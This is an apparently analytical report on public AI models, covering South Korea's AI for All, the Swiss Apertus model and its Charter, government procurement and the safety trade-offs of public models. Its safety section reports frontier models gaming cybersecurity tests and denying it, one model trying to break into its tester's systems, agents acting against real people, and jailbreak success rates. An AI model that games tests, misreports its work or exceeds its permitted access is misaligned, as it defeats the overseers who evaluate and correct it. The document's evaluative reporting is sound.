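Switching assistants could become harder as agents spread. Someone who has given an assistant access to a bank account, a calendar and several years of correspondence would have far more to lose by switching than someone who uses it to look things up. Sixty per cent of the Korean adults surveyed used AI to search for information, and 54% said they would like to use it for everyday personal tasks.

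## Ways to bring a public AI model to users

People rarely switch assistants unless something prompts them, so a public model needs a way to reach them. Proposals range from placing it inside a popular messaging app to making it the standard tool in government offices. The resulting use is voluntary when someone picks the public model even though they could do the same task as easily with a private assistant. It is captive when they have no practical alternative, for example because their employer has installed only one program. Captive users may be well served, but their number doesn't show whether they like the product.

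### Messaging apps, phone calls and government services

South Korea's AI for All will use channels that people already have. Kakao's version will probably appear as an entry in KakaoTalk's chat list, according to iNews24's *카톡서 "나한테 맞는 복지 혜택 알려줘"* (2026). KakaoTalk has close to 50 million users, so Kakao will reach its target of 5 million users a month if one in ten opens the service. Kakao executive Kim Se-woong said in 정's *카카오 "톡하면 AI가 임무 완수하는 완결형 추구* (2026) that Korean mobile services struggle to grow if they don't attract a million users early. He based the 5 million target partly on how fast Kakao's payment service grew inside the same app, and partly on ambition.

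SK Telecom will offer agents by phone call and text message for people who find apps difficult. It also plans to turn its assistant, A., into its AI for All service. *Korea to debut gov't-backed AI agents, heating up competition with Pickle* (Nam, 2026) reports that A. has more than 10 million monthly users, almost ten times the 1.07 million that Mobile Index counted in the app. The larger figure probably includes people who use A. through SK Telecom's other products. SK Telecom will drop the assistant's streaming features and its chatbot based on foreign models, so some users will lose the features they came for.

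When a state offers a public AI model through existing channels, people don't have to install and learn a new app. But the state then depends on the companies that own those channels, and the computing bill grows each time someone tries the service out of curiosity. Kakao will decide how prominently KakaoTalk displays the service, much as Google decides what Android users see.

AI for All's connection to government services gives it an advantage over foreign assistants such as ChatGPT but little over Naver, because Korean companies already have much of the same access. Seoul Shinmun's *"대출 서류 떼줘" 한마디면 AI국민비서가 알아서 척척* (2026) reports that an assistant the interior ministry launched with Naver handles about 100 kinds of official document and 1,200 kinds of public facility booking. KakaoTalk users can check their state pension contributions and apply to join the scheme voluntarily, and ZDNet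 Korea reported in September that the government would extend this to other private apps from December.

Some people want AI to help them with government services, but more want it to search and answer questions, which ChatGPT already does well. In a survey of 1,000 people aged 20 to 59, reported in Financial News' *전국민 무료 '모두의 AI' 내달 출시* (2026), the most popular functions of AI for All were searching and answering questions (68.5%), followed by guidance on public services and help applying for them (38.6%).

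The government's own experiment with AI search looks much more successful, but the ministry probably counted the same person again on each visit. ETNews' *"등본 줘" 말 한마디면 끝* (2026) reports that a trial on the main government portal had 28.48 million cumulative users and 30.46 million queries in about three months, or 1.07 queries per user. If the users were all different people, more than half the population would have used it, nearly all of them once. About 93% typed keywords, as they would in a search box, so most had probably come to the portal for a document and used whatever search tool they found there.

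Agents that submit applications raise harder problems. Financial News reports that the government has no common rule on how much access private operators may have to its systems, and hasn't settled whether the operator or the agency is liable if an agent files the wrong application. Officials planned to decide on access after a trial, but only people involved in the services took part, so officials can't have learned much from it about how a confused pensioner would fare.

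A public broadcaster could also deliver a public model. In *Could a national, public ‘CanGPT’ be Canada’s answer to ChatGPT?*, McKelvey proposes that Canada's Parliament sponsor a model and widen the mandate of CBC/Radio-Canada to give people access to it. The broadcaster's multilingual archive could help train the model, and Canadians could debate the model's rules of use through democratic institutions. McKelvey concedes that funding, updates and performance remain open questions. People would already know the broadcaster's name, but the model would be exposed to the same political risks as the broadcaster.

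### The Public AI Inference Utility

The Public AI Inference Utility is a non-profit service that runs Apertus for the public on donated computing time. It opened the day the Swiss team released the model. Mozilla, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Cultural Innovation gave grants to the team behind the service, according to Public AI's *International Access to Swiss AI's Apertus Language Model Now Available* (2025).

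Such a shared service could also give developers the feedback they lose when many companies run the same open model. With users' consent, it could collect records of failed answers and pass them to whoever trains the next version. Tan and colleagues want governments to fund running models as well as training them. Tan is also the Utility's lead maintainer.

They consider the objection that companies such as Replicate and OpenRouter already run open models cheaply for anyone. They reply that a company can change its terms or withdraw. But a donor can withdraw too, so the reply supports a Utility with secure public funding better than it supports the present one. They also acknowledge that publicly funded inference would benefit Meta and other companies by making products built on open models more profitable. Some of the subsidy would therefore reach the firms that public AI is meant to counterbalance.

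The Utility's launch statement gives no target for users, and the paper by Tan and colleagues gives no user count. A count would be unusually informative because almost everyone who visits the Utility could have opened ChatGPT instead. Even 50,000 regular users would be better evidence of people's preferences than a million civil servants with the same program on their computers.

### Government purchasing

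A government can bring users to a public model by buying it for its own staff. Many governments are already choosing AI tools for their employees. South Korea planned to extend On-AI, which helps officials review laws and draft reports, to 47 central ministries by December 2026 (박, 2026, *복지·세금도 AI가 24시간 상담…2027년 ‘AI국민비서’ 도입*). Canada's federal service has CanChat, an internal alternative to ChatGPT, while California has arranged access to ChatGPT itself. Tan and colleagues argue that governments should make their existing AI spending serve the public interest better, which doesn't require a larger budget.

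When an institution buys a public model for its staff, the developer gets a steady income and doesn't have to win users over one at a time. But the purchase can cost the institution more than it saves if the public model is worse. Suppose a ministry has 10,000 employees and could buy a private assistant for $20 a month each, or $2.4 million a year. A free public model would save that money. But if it saved each employee ten minutes less a week than the private one, the ministry would lose about 77,000 hours over 46 working weeks, worth $3.8 million at $50 an hour. In this example, the public model is cheaper only if the difference is less than about six minutes per employee per week.

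In a hospital, the comparison would have to include errors as well as time, since a bad summary of a patient's notes could do far more harm than a slow one. Staff who dislike the official tool may also paste confidential documents into a private company's assistant on their own phones, and the employer would lose the privacy it chose the public model to protect.

Reported experience suggests that purchasing works best for narrow tasks. Ticino's officials use Apertus for translation, which it does well. Munich replaced software for nearly every task, and problems with specialist programs helped end the project. An employer could avoid much of the risk by testing both tools on its own documents without telling staff which is which, then offering both and recording which one people keep using. The public model would have fewer guaranteed users, but those who stayed with it would have chosen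 it.

### An "Airbus for AI"

The "Airbus for AI" proposal is meant to address the low quality of public models. Public AI describes it as a laboratory for the most advanced AI, built from existing national laboratories and leading national companies. Tan and colleagues describe a structure of many national bodies, each organised as a public utility. Members would pool money, computers and researchers, and each country could offer the resulting models through its own channels.

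Airbus is an encouraging example. French and German manufacturers formed it in 1970, and Spanish and British companies joined later. Governments lent the partners much of the money for new aircraft, to be repaid from sales. Airbus's first plane, the A300, sold poorly until 1977, when Eastern Air Lines, an American carrier, borrowed four for six months at almost no charge. Eastern then ordered 23. In 2003 Airbus delivered more airliners than Boeing for the first time.

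Eastern's trial, like the payments that got Google users to try Bing, let a sceptical customer find out that an unfamiliar product was good. But Airbus took 33 years to overtake Boeing, and it sold its planes to airlines that could test them expertly and pay for each one. Updated versions of the A320, which entered service in 1988, are still selling, whereas a public laboratory may have to replace its model every two years. A free public assistant would also have no sales revenue to repay the loans.

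Airbus is the success that people remember, but pooled effort can also produce an excellent product that hardly anyone buys. Britain and France developed the supersonic Concorde together at about the same time as Airbus, with some of the same manufacturers, and only their own national airlines bought it. Those airlines were captive customers, like ministries that are the only users of a public model, so their orders were weak evidence of what other airlines wanted.

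Joint development would let members share the cost of training, but it wouldn't reduce the cost of answering each user's questions. Europe's OpenEuroLLM, the closest example so far, still operates on a much smaller scale than the leading companies.

### Rules for private companies

Governments can also make it easier for people to leave private assistants by requiring choice screens, which ask people to pick a product from a list when they set up a device. Since 2024 the European Union's Digital Markets Act has required Google to show one for search engines on Android phones. A similar screen for assistants could include a public one. It would cost the government little, but in the search experiment by Allcott and colleagues, asking people to choose barely changed which search engine they used.

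Paying people for a trial had a much larger effect. South Korea's government is considering vouchers as well as the president's "data dividend" to attract users and encourage competition, according to 이데일리. A voucher valid for any approved assistant would let people choose, while the dividend would reward them only for using AI for All.

Portability rules would let people take their chat history and the assistant's notes about them to a new service, as phone customers in many countries can keep their number. European law already gives people a right to a machine-readable copy of data they have provided, but a file of old conversations helps only if the next assistant can use it. A common format would make switching easier for people with years of work in one assistant. It would also create a privacy risk, because a dishonest app could persuade people to hand over everything at once. It is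 unknown how many people would then switch.

Connection standards may matter more as people begin to use agents. Nam reports that Pickle, an agent from a Korean-founded startup in the United States, passed 400,000 monthly users in Korea in just over 40 days. It books restaurants and phones customer service centres. Companies soon began shutting it out:

- Naver restricted links between Pickle and its accounts on December 2.
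- The fashion site Musinsa and the railway company Korail blocked it, partly because agents might beat other customers to limited goods and train tickets.
- The shopping site Coupang decided to admit only agents it has approved.
- All three mobile phone companies restricted agents from dealing with their customer service on someone's behalf.

The phone companies refuse AI agents because they find it hard to confirm who the customer is and what the agent may do, and because it is unclear who is responsible when something goes wrong, according to 서's *피클, 가입자 본인 확인과 권한 위임 범위 파악 어려워* (2026). Two of them, SK Telecom and KT, lead AI for All groups. SK Telecom's new agent is supposed to make calls for its users, and other companies could refuse it too. Platforms also have commercial reasons to refuse agents. Naver and Kakao worry about losing direct contact with their users, according to ETNews'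 *AI 에이전트에 흔들리는 플랫폼 생태계* (2026).

A connection standard would specify how an agent proves whom it acts for, what it may do, and who pays for its mistakes. Any agent that met it could connect, much as the rules for Pix and UPI gave smaller payment firms access to the banks. The science ministry began talks among the agent makers, platforms and phone companies on December 4.

The government has a conflict of interest here. Musinsa blocks Pickle but is one of KT's partners, and the government wants AI for All to book train tickets, which Korail doesn't let Pickle do. Private deals and government favour could give AI for All access that its rivals lack. An open standard would remove that advantage, because ChatGPT could meet it too, but people who kept using AI for All would be doing so by choice.

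### Counting voluntary and captive users

Suppose AI for All reports 10 million monthly users at the end of 2027. Six million might use it only to get documents that no other assistant can obtain, one million because their employers installed it, and three million for questions they could have asked ChatGPT. If the government then opened its document services to every assistant and employers offered a choice, only the last group's past use would suggest that they would stay.

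| Way of reaching users | Use it mainly creates | More informative than total users |
|---|---|---|
| KakaoTalk, phone calls and texts | Voluntary, helped by prominent placement | Share of new users who return the next month |
| Exclusive access to government services | Captive | Applications completed, and time saved compared with the old website |
| Public AI Inference Utility | Voluntary | Regular users, and the cost of serving each |
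| Standard tool for public employees | Captive | Which tool staff use when they have both |
| Airbus for AI | Depends on how each country offers the models | Customers who adopt them without a government order |
| Choice screens, portability and open connections | Voluntary | Share who choose the public assistant and still use it after a month |

The difference matters most for yardstick competition. A private company has a reason to cut its price or improve its privacy terms if its own customers are leaving for a public assistant, but not if people use that assistant only because the tax office requires it. Captive use also hides faults, because people who can't leave still count as users however bad the service becomes. The Korean ministry may replace operators that have too few users, so it could end up keeping a poor one that has a prominent place on people's phones. Kakao said its trial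 would check whether people come back after their first visit, which is a better test than the number of users.

Captive users, who have no other assistant to choose from, can still gain from using one. Kakao, for example, wants its agent to tell older people about benefits they are missing and complete the application for them, and anyone who receives money that way is better off. Officials should evaluate that service by comparing the number of successful claims with the number before the agent existed.

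## What few users would mean for AI safety

AI safety is the effort to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm by malfunctioning, being misused, or giving their owners too much power. Supporters of public AI expect it to improve safety in at least six ways. Some of these depend on people choosing a public model over ChatGPT, but others would work even if hardly anyone did.

| Claimed benefit | Users it needs |
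|---|---|
| Private firms have to match a safer public product | Many, and free to leave |
| The public influences how models behave | None to write the rules, many for the rules to matter |
| A few companies hold less power | Many |
| There is a fallback if a private supplier fails or withdraws | A few, plus spare computing power |
| Public staff can test the most advanced models | None |
| Researchers can study an open model | None, though a few help |

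### Competing on safety

Companies would have the most reason to match a public model's safeguards if they were losing customers to it. Suppose 20 million people in a country use AI assistants, and each earns a private firm $48 a year. A public assistant with 2% of them would take 400,000 users and $19 million a year from private firms, while one with 30% would take 6 million users and $288 million. Suppose also that the firms could win users back by copying one of the public assistant's safeguards, at a cost of $50 million a year. With the smaller public assistant, they would lose money even if every user returned, but with the larger one they would gain if more than about 17% of the lost users did.

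This assumes that people left because of the safeguard. Users can see advertisements and privacy settings, but not whether a company has checked if its model could help someone make a weapon. Competition would therefore improve the safeguards that users notice and do little for the rest. There is little evidence that public options in health insurance have made rivals cut even their prices, which buyers can easily compare.

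Even a public model with no customers can put pressure on companies by proving that a practice is possible. Apertus's developers removed documents from its training data if the owners had blocked AI crawlers after the documents were copied, so other developers can no longer credibly tell regulators that this can't be done. They can still object that it makes a model worse, and Apertus's test scores are some evidence for this.

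### The Swiss AI Charter

Apertus is also the best-documented attempt to give a public model public values. Its developers wrote an eleven-article Swiss AI Charter. Some articles, such as those on accurate answers and respectful language, would suit any assistant. Others draw on Swiss political traditions, including neutrality, privacy and collective decision-making. The tenth requires humans to keep ultimate control and forbids the model to seek power or try to preserve itself.

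Hernández-Cano and colleagues describe how the Charter entered the training:

1. The team separated ordinary questions from controversial ones, meaning those that involve moral, political or cultural values. For ordinary questions, it used an existing scoring model that others had trained on 26 million comparisons between answers.
2. For each controversial question, Apertus wrote ten answers.
3. Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, received the full Charter and marked each answer from 1 to 9 for how well it followed the text. It then compared the five best answers with one another.
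4. Training made Apertus more likely to give answers that ranked high among the ten. An answer that did at least as well as eight of them earned a reward of 0.8.

No one rated the answers against the Charter. The method resembles one that Anthropic developed, so a private company can also train a model on written principles.

To find out whether the public agreed with the Charter, the team recruited 163 Swiss residents through a university laboratory and Prolific, a website that finds paid survey participants. About 140 of them passed an attention check. They rated how far chatbots should follow each article. Leaving out neutral answers, average agreement was 97%, and the least popular article, which limits the model to educating people without giving licensed professional advice, had 93%. Counting neutral answers, average agreement was about 91%.

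This is weak evidence of public governance. Few people would oppose accurate answers or preventing harm, so high agreement was likely. The respondents judged each article separately and never had to say what a chatbot should do when preventing harm conflicts with respecting a user's choice. In a second task, they ranked the articles by importance, and collective decision-making, one of the most distinctively Swiss articles, ranked among the lowest. They could not add or remove an article, and an AI model then decided what the articles meant in each case.

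EPFL, one of the universities behind Apertus, has shown that it can consult people more thoroughly. In November 2025 it organised an assembly with the University of Geneva, described in EPFL's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). The organisers surveyed 734 residents of French-speaking Switzerland, and 40 citizens then worked out 20 proposals. These concern AI in general and don't bind the Apertus team.

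The public governs a model if it can change the rules against the developers' wishes. Swiss voters cannot do this with the Charter, because the team keeps the project independent of politics. Sanders and Schneier do report plans for a broader democratic process for later versions. Schlag (2026), one of the project's leaders, says in the slides *Democratizing the Foundation for Global Sovereign AI* that the Charter "reflects our current view" of how models should behave. So far, the public owns the model and can read its rules, and the team has consulted a few people about them.

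By version 1.5, the document had also been renamed the Apertus Charter, according to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026). The new name fits a model that people use in many countries, but makes it harder to say which public should govern the model.

The public may be able to influence AI without a public model. Sanders and colleagues describe Taiwan's Alignment Assemblies, in which citizens gave their views on AI in a collaboration that included OpenAI and Anthropic. A company can ignore such advice, whereas a public developer could be legally required to follow it. But if only 2% of people use the public model, the rules citizens write for it would apply only to those users' conversations with it.

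### Concentrated power and a fallback

In a slide deck, Schlag warns that whoever develops a model controls how it behaves, and whoever runs it gets access to users' "intimate data". If few people use a public model, both powers stay with companies. They may stay there even if many people use it, if companies run it. For example, South Korea's AI for All could reach 10 million people, but three private groups would hold their data.

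A public AI model can work as a fallback with far fewer users. Vincent and colleagues imagine an industry that processes medical text and comes to rely on one AI model, then faces massive disruption when the model's owner changes its policies. A hospital that keeps a public model on its own computers could keep processing medical text.

A fallback for everyone would be much more expensive than one for essential workers. The Korean ministry's plan implies about 5,000 daily users for each graphics processor, so a public service with 400,000 users needs 80 processors. If a private assistant failed and its 10 million daily users all moved over, the public service would need 2,080, and no government is likely to keep 2,000 expensive chips idle in case that happens. Covering 200,000 hospital, court and emergency workers would take only 40. Those workers would have to use the model occasionally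 in normal times to learn its faults before an emergency.

### Testing without a product

Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the government's science department, influences AI safety but offers the public no assistant. It started in November 2023 and studies what advanced models can do and how to reduce their risks. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release and with bringing skilled engineers into government for less than companies pay. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies.

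In July 2026 the institute reported that five of the most advanced models had all cheated on cybersecurity tasks, for example by getting round the rules of a test instead of solving it. Most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). The institute's automated monitor may have missed some cases, so the true rate could be higher. In one test that a configuration mistake had made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own testing systems.

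The institute has also measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones in cybersecurity. It found that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Anyone can download both models, so the institute didn't need a company's permission to test them.

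The institute does need permission to test closed models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that it cannot legally compel companies to share their models and depends on their goodwill. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported in September that neither company would let the institute test certain new models, and that this was Anthropic's second refusal within a month. A popular public assistant would not have solved this, because having its own model doesn't give a government access to other developers' models.

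Testing is also dangerous. In August the AI Security Institute disclosed that AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had gone well beyond their task and acted against real people. It paused its riskiest tests, tightened the agents' internet access and began monitoring them live. It had resumed most testing by October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

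The institute's record suggests that officials can learn a lot from testing other people's models, though they would have to build one to learn some things, such as what a developer gives up by discarding data.

### What researchers gain from an open model

Researchers can study a fully open model even if few people use it. The Apertus team publishes copies of the model from different stages of training, so a researcher can look for the point at which an unwanted behavior first appears and the data that might have caused it. Ibrahim (2025), in *Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts*, reported that Apertus reproduces biases found in large commercial systems, so researchers can use an open model to study biases it shares with closed models they cannot inspect.

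Apertus is less useful as a substitute for the most capable systems. An agent has to be quite skilled to attack the computers used to test it, and Apertus is weak at programming. Research on the behaviour that most worries the British institute will still need access to the companies' models.

A few users would help researchers too. Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026) reports that the Apertus team has arranged to receive voluntary feedback from users of Lumo, an assistant from the Swiss company Proton. The developers could learn a lot from a few thousand detailed complaints, even if they came from a tiny share of the market.

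### Four dangers

Public models could also make AI less safe.

A company that finds a dangerous flaw in a hosted assistant can change it overnight, but a laboratory that has published a model's weights can't recall the old copies when it releases a corrected version. Anyone with a copy can also train the safeguards out of it. The Apertus team accepts this and tried to limit the danger earlier by filtering toxic text and personal information out of the training data. Such filters wouldn't necessarily catch instructions for making a poison in a laboratory if they were written in polite language.

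Defenders of Apertus reply that it adds little to the existing danger. A criminal who wants help breaking into computers would choose one of the stronger Chinese models, which are also free to download. Ibrahim (2026) points out in *Switzerland's open AI model could help guard the web* that people who protect computer systems can use open models too. The first reply is convincing as long as public models are well behind, so it would fail for a successful "Airbus for AI". But public governance doesn't require open weights. A public laboratory could publish its rules and test results, let approved researchers inspect the model, and keep the weights private. Vincent and colleagues likewise suggest different degrees of transparency for models where full openness conflicts with safety.

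**A state-backed rival could speed up an AI race.** Companies that fear losing customers or prestige may release models sooner and test them less. Governments may do the same if they see AI as a contest between nations. A government that owns a leading laboratory would also have a reason to regulate it lightly.

Schlag, quoted by EPFL, says that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". Its budget supports his claim, since a leading company can spend more on computing in a day than the whole model cost. A public laboratory might even slow an AI race, because a government can promise other governments that it will limit its own laboratory and let them inspect it. That argument is weaker for the Airbus proposal, whose supporters want a frontier laboratory. Whether a public model speeds up a race depends more on its budget and ambitions than on its number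 of users.

**Public models may have weaker safeguards.** The Apertus developers tested Apertus with HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests about weapons, cybercrime, harassment and other subjects. The table gives the percentage of requests that succeeded, so lower is safer. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get round a model's safety rules.

| Model | Direct requests | Jailbreaks written by people |
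|---|---|---|
| Apertus, 70 billion parameters | 10.3 | 36.2 |
| EuroLLM, 22 billion (fully open) | 5.3 | 8.5 |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion (fully open) | 9.7 | 25.1 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion (Meta) | 24.7 | 41.6 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion (Google) | 29.1 | 53.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion (Alibaba) | 13.1 | 10.1 |

Apertus was better at refusing direct harmful requests than the three commercial models in the table, but simple jailbreaks worked on it more than a third of the time. Its developers chose not to pursue jailbreak resistance because they thought that anyone could remove it from an open model, and that whoever runs a service should add their own filters. That makes sense for a model that others build on, but someone has to add the filters before the public uses it.

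The comparison covers only open-weight models, so it doesn't show how Apertus performs against ChatGPT or Claude. The developers also tested safety in twelve languages, none of them a national language of Switzerland, although the training data covered about 1,800. They checked by hand whether the model would help with weapons or produce medical disinformation, false claims about private individuals, or propaganda in less common languages. They found room for improvement but nothing that justified delaying the release. All these results are for the first version of Apertus.

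Private safeguards aren't reliable either. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* summarises tests in which the time needed to find a general jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. Every system tested was still vulnerable. But companies are spending heavily on the problem and can monitor their own servers for misuse. A public service would need enough staff to do the same.

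**A government could use a popular assistant for surveillance or propaganda.** People tell assistants about their illnesses, debts and political doubts. Schlag's warning about whoever runs a model applies to a ministry as much as to a foreign company. A ministry also controls the police and the tax office. In the Washington Examiner, Nighohossian argues that whoever holds power would influence which news sources a government model relies on.

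Public broadcasting gives some grounds for this fear. Governments have used funding to pressure broadcasters, though those with legal protection have often resisted. Similar protection for a public assistant might include an independent board, several years of guaranteed funding and a ban on passing conversations to other agencies without a court order. People could also run the model on their own computers, so no operator sees what they ask.

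Open weights give limited protection. Anyone can inspect the published model, but the service can add hidden instructions before each conversation or run a slightly different version. Independent testers would therefore have to question the live service regularly and compare its answers with the published model's. Governments can also demand a private assistant's records or threaten its owner, but a government would find it harder to secretly manipulate several competing companies than one service it runs itself.

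### Public models with 2% and 30% of use

In the country with 20 million users, a public assistant with 2% of them and one with 30% would have quite different effects.

| | 2% (400,000 users) | 30% (6 million users) |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure on private firms | Only by proving that something can be done | Considerable, if users are free to leave |
| Public influence over behaviour | Affects few conversations | Affects what millions of people read |
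| Power of the largest companies | Almost unchanged | Smaller, unless companies run the service |
| Fallback | Possible for essential workers | Wider, but its own failure would affect millions |
| Testing and research | The same | The same |
| Misuse of open weights | Depends on the model's ability | Depends on the model's ability |
| Speeding up a race | Unlikely without a frontier budget | More likely |
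| Weak safeguards | Harm a few people | Harm many |
| Surveillance and propaganda | Limited | Serious |

A public model with 2% of users would still provide the benefits of testing and research, and could serve as a fallback for essential workers. Its main danger comes from the release of its weights, and doesn't depend on how many people use it. At current AI capabilities, that danger is small.

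At 30%, the benefits and dangers that depend on use grow together. Suppose each person asks four questions a day, and one answer in a million is seriously dangerous. The small service would give about 580 such answers a year and the large one about 8,800. If the private assistants these people would otherwise use gave such answers half as often, the small public service would add about 290 dangerous answers a year and the large one about 4,400. If the public service were safer than its rivals, it would prevent harm on the same scale.

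The effect of propaganda also grows with the number of users. If a government biased the AI's answers before an election and changed the vote of one user in a hundred, that would be 4,000 votes in the first case and 60,000 in the second, enough to decide many close elections.

The worst case would be 6 million mostly captive users, because private firms would be under little pressure to improve their safeguards but the government would still hold all those people's conversations. A large public assistant is therefore safest when people can easily leave it if they stop trusting it.

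### If public models stay marginal

If public models stay at around 2%, most people will use private assistants, and governments will have to protect them by other means. Sanders and colleagues, who favour public AI, concede that speedy and strong regulation might make it less urgent.

**Evaluation** would need legal force. A testing body would need the right to see a model before release, enough time and computing power to examine it, and a duty to keep companies' secrets. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks are now emerging earlier, while models are still in development. Testing only finished models would therefore be too late. The institute says it wants to develop good practice that could later inform formal standards, not impose requirements. That approach may keep companies cooperative, but it gives the institute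 no way to compel those that refuse. Somebody would also need the power to delay a release when test results are bad.

Regulation would have to set the minimum standards that a strong public rival might otherwise have set. It could require companies to publish the principles they train their models on, report serious incidents and give customers notice before withdrawing a model that essential services depend on. It could also require them to respond publicly when a citizens' assembly objects to how a model behaves.

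A public model with few users can still help regulators decide what to require of developers. European law requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. AIAL's *Apertus v1.5* (2026), an evaluation by an Irish research group, gave the model's summary 87 out of 100 for transparency but only 48 for the clarity of its general information. Regulators can use such scores to judge what other developers could reasonably provide and see where even a willing developer falls short.

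**Liability**, the duty to pay for harm one causes, matters most for dangers that customers can't see. Suppose a safeguard costs a company $50 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $2 billion accident from 5% to 2%. It prevents $60 million of expected harm a year, so a company that had to pay for all the damage would adopt it. A company that expected to pay for only half would save just $30 million a year, so it would not adopt the safeguard.

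Liability works badly for the largest disasters. If a company has $5 billion and could cause $100 billion of damage, it can pay for at most a twentieth of it. A safeguard that cut the yearly chance of such a disaster by a tenth of a percentage point would be worth $100 million a year to society but only $5 million to the company. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap, but for harm on that scale a government has to rely on testing models beforehand. Lawmakers would also have to decide who pays when someone strips the safeguards from an open-weight model and uses it to hurt people. If the original developer always pays, universities may stop publishing models, but if it never pays, developers have less reason to be careful about what they release.

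These measures depend on governments too, and a government that would abuse a public assistant could also write bad rules for private ones. But the measures cover the 98% of users whom a marginal public model doesn't reach. They would do much less about concentrated power, because large companies can afford the lawyers and testers that strict rules require more easily than small ones can. To reduce that power, governments would also need competition law and rules that let people move their data to another assistant.
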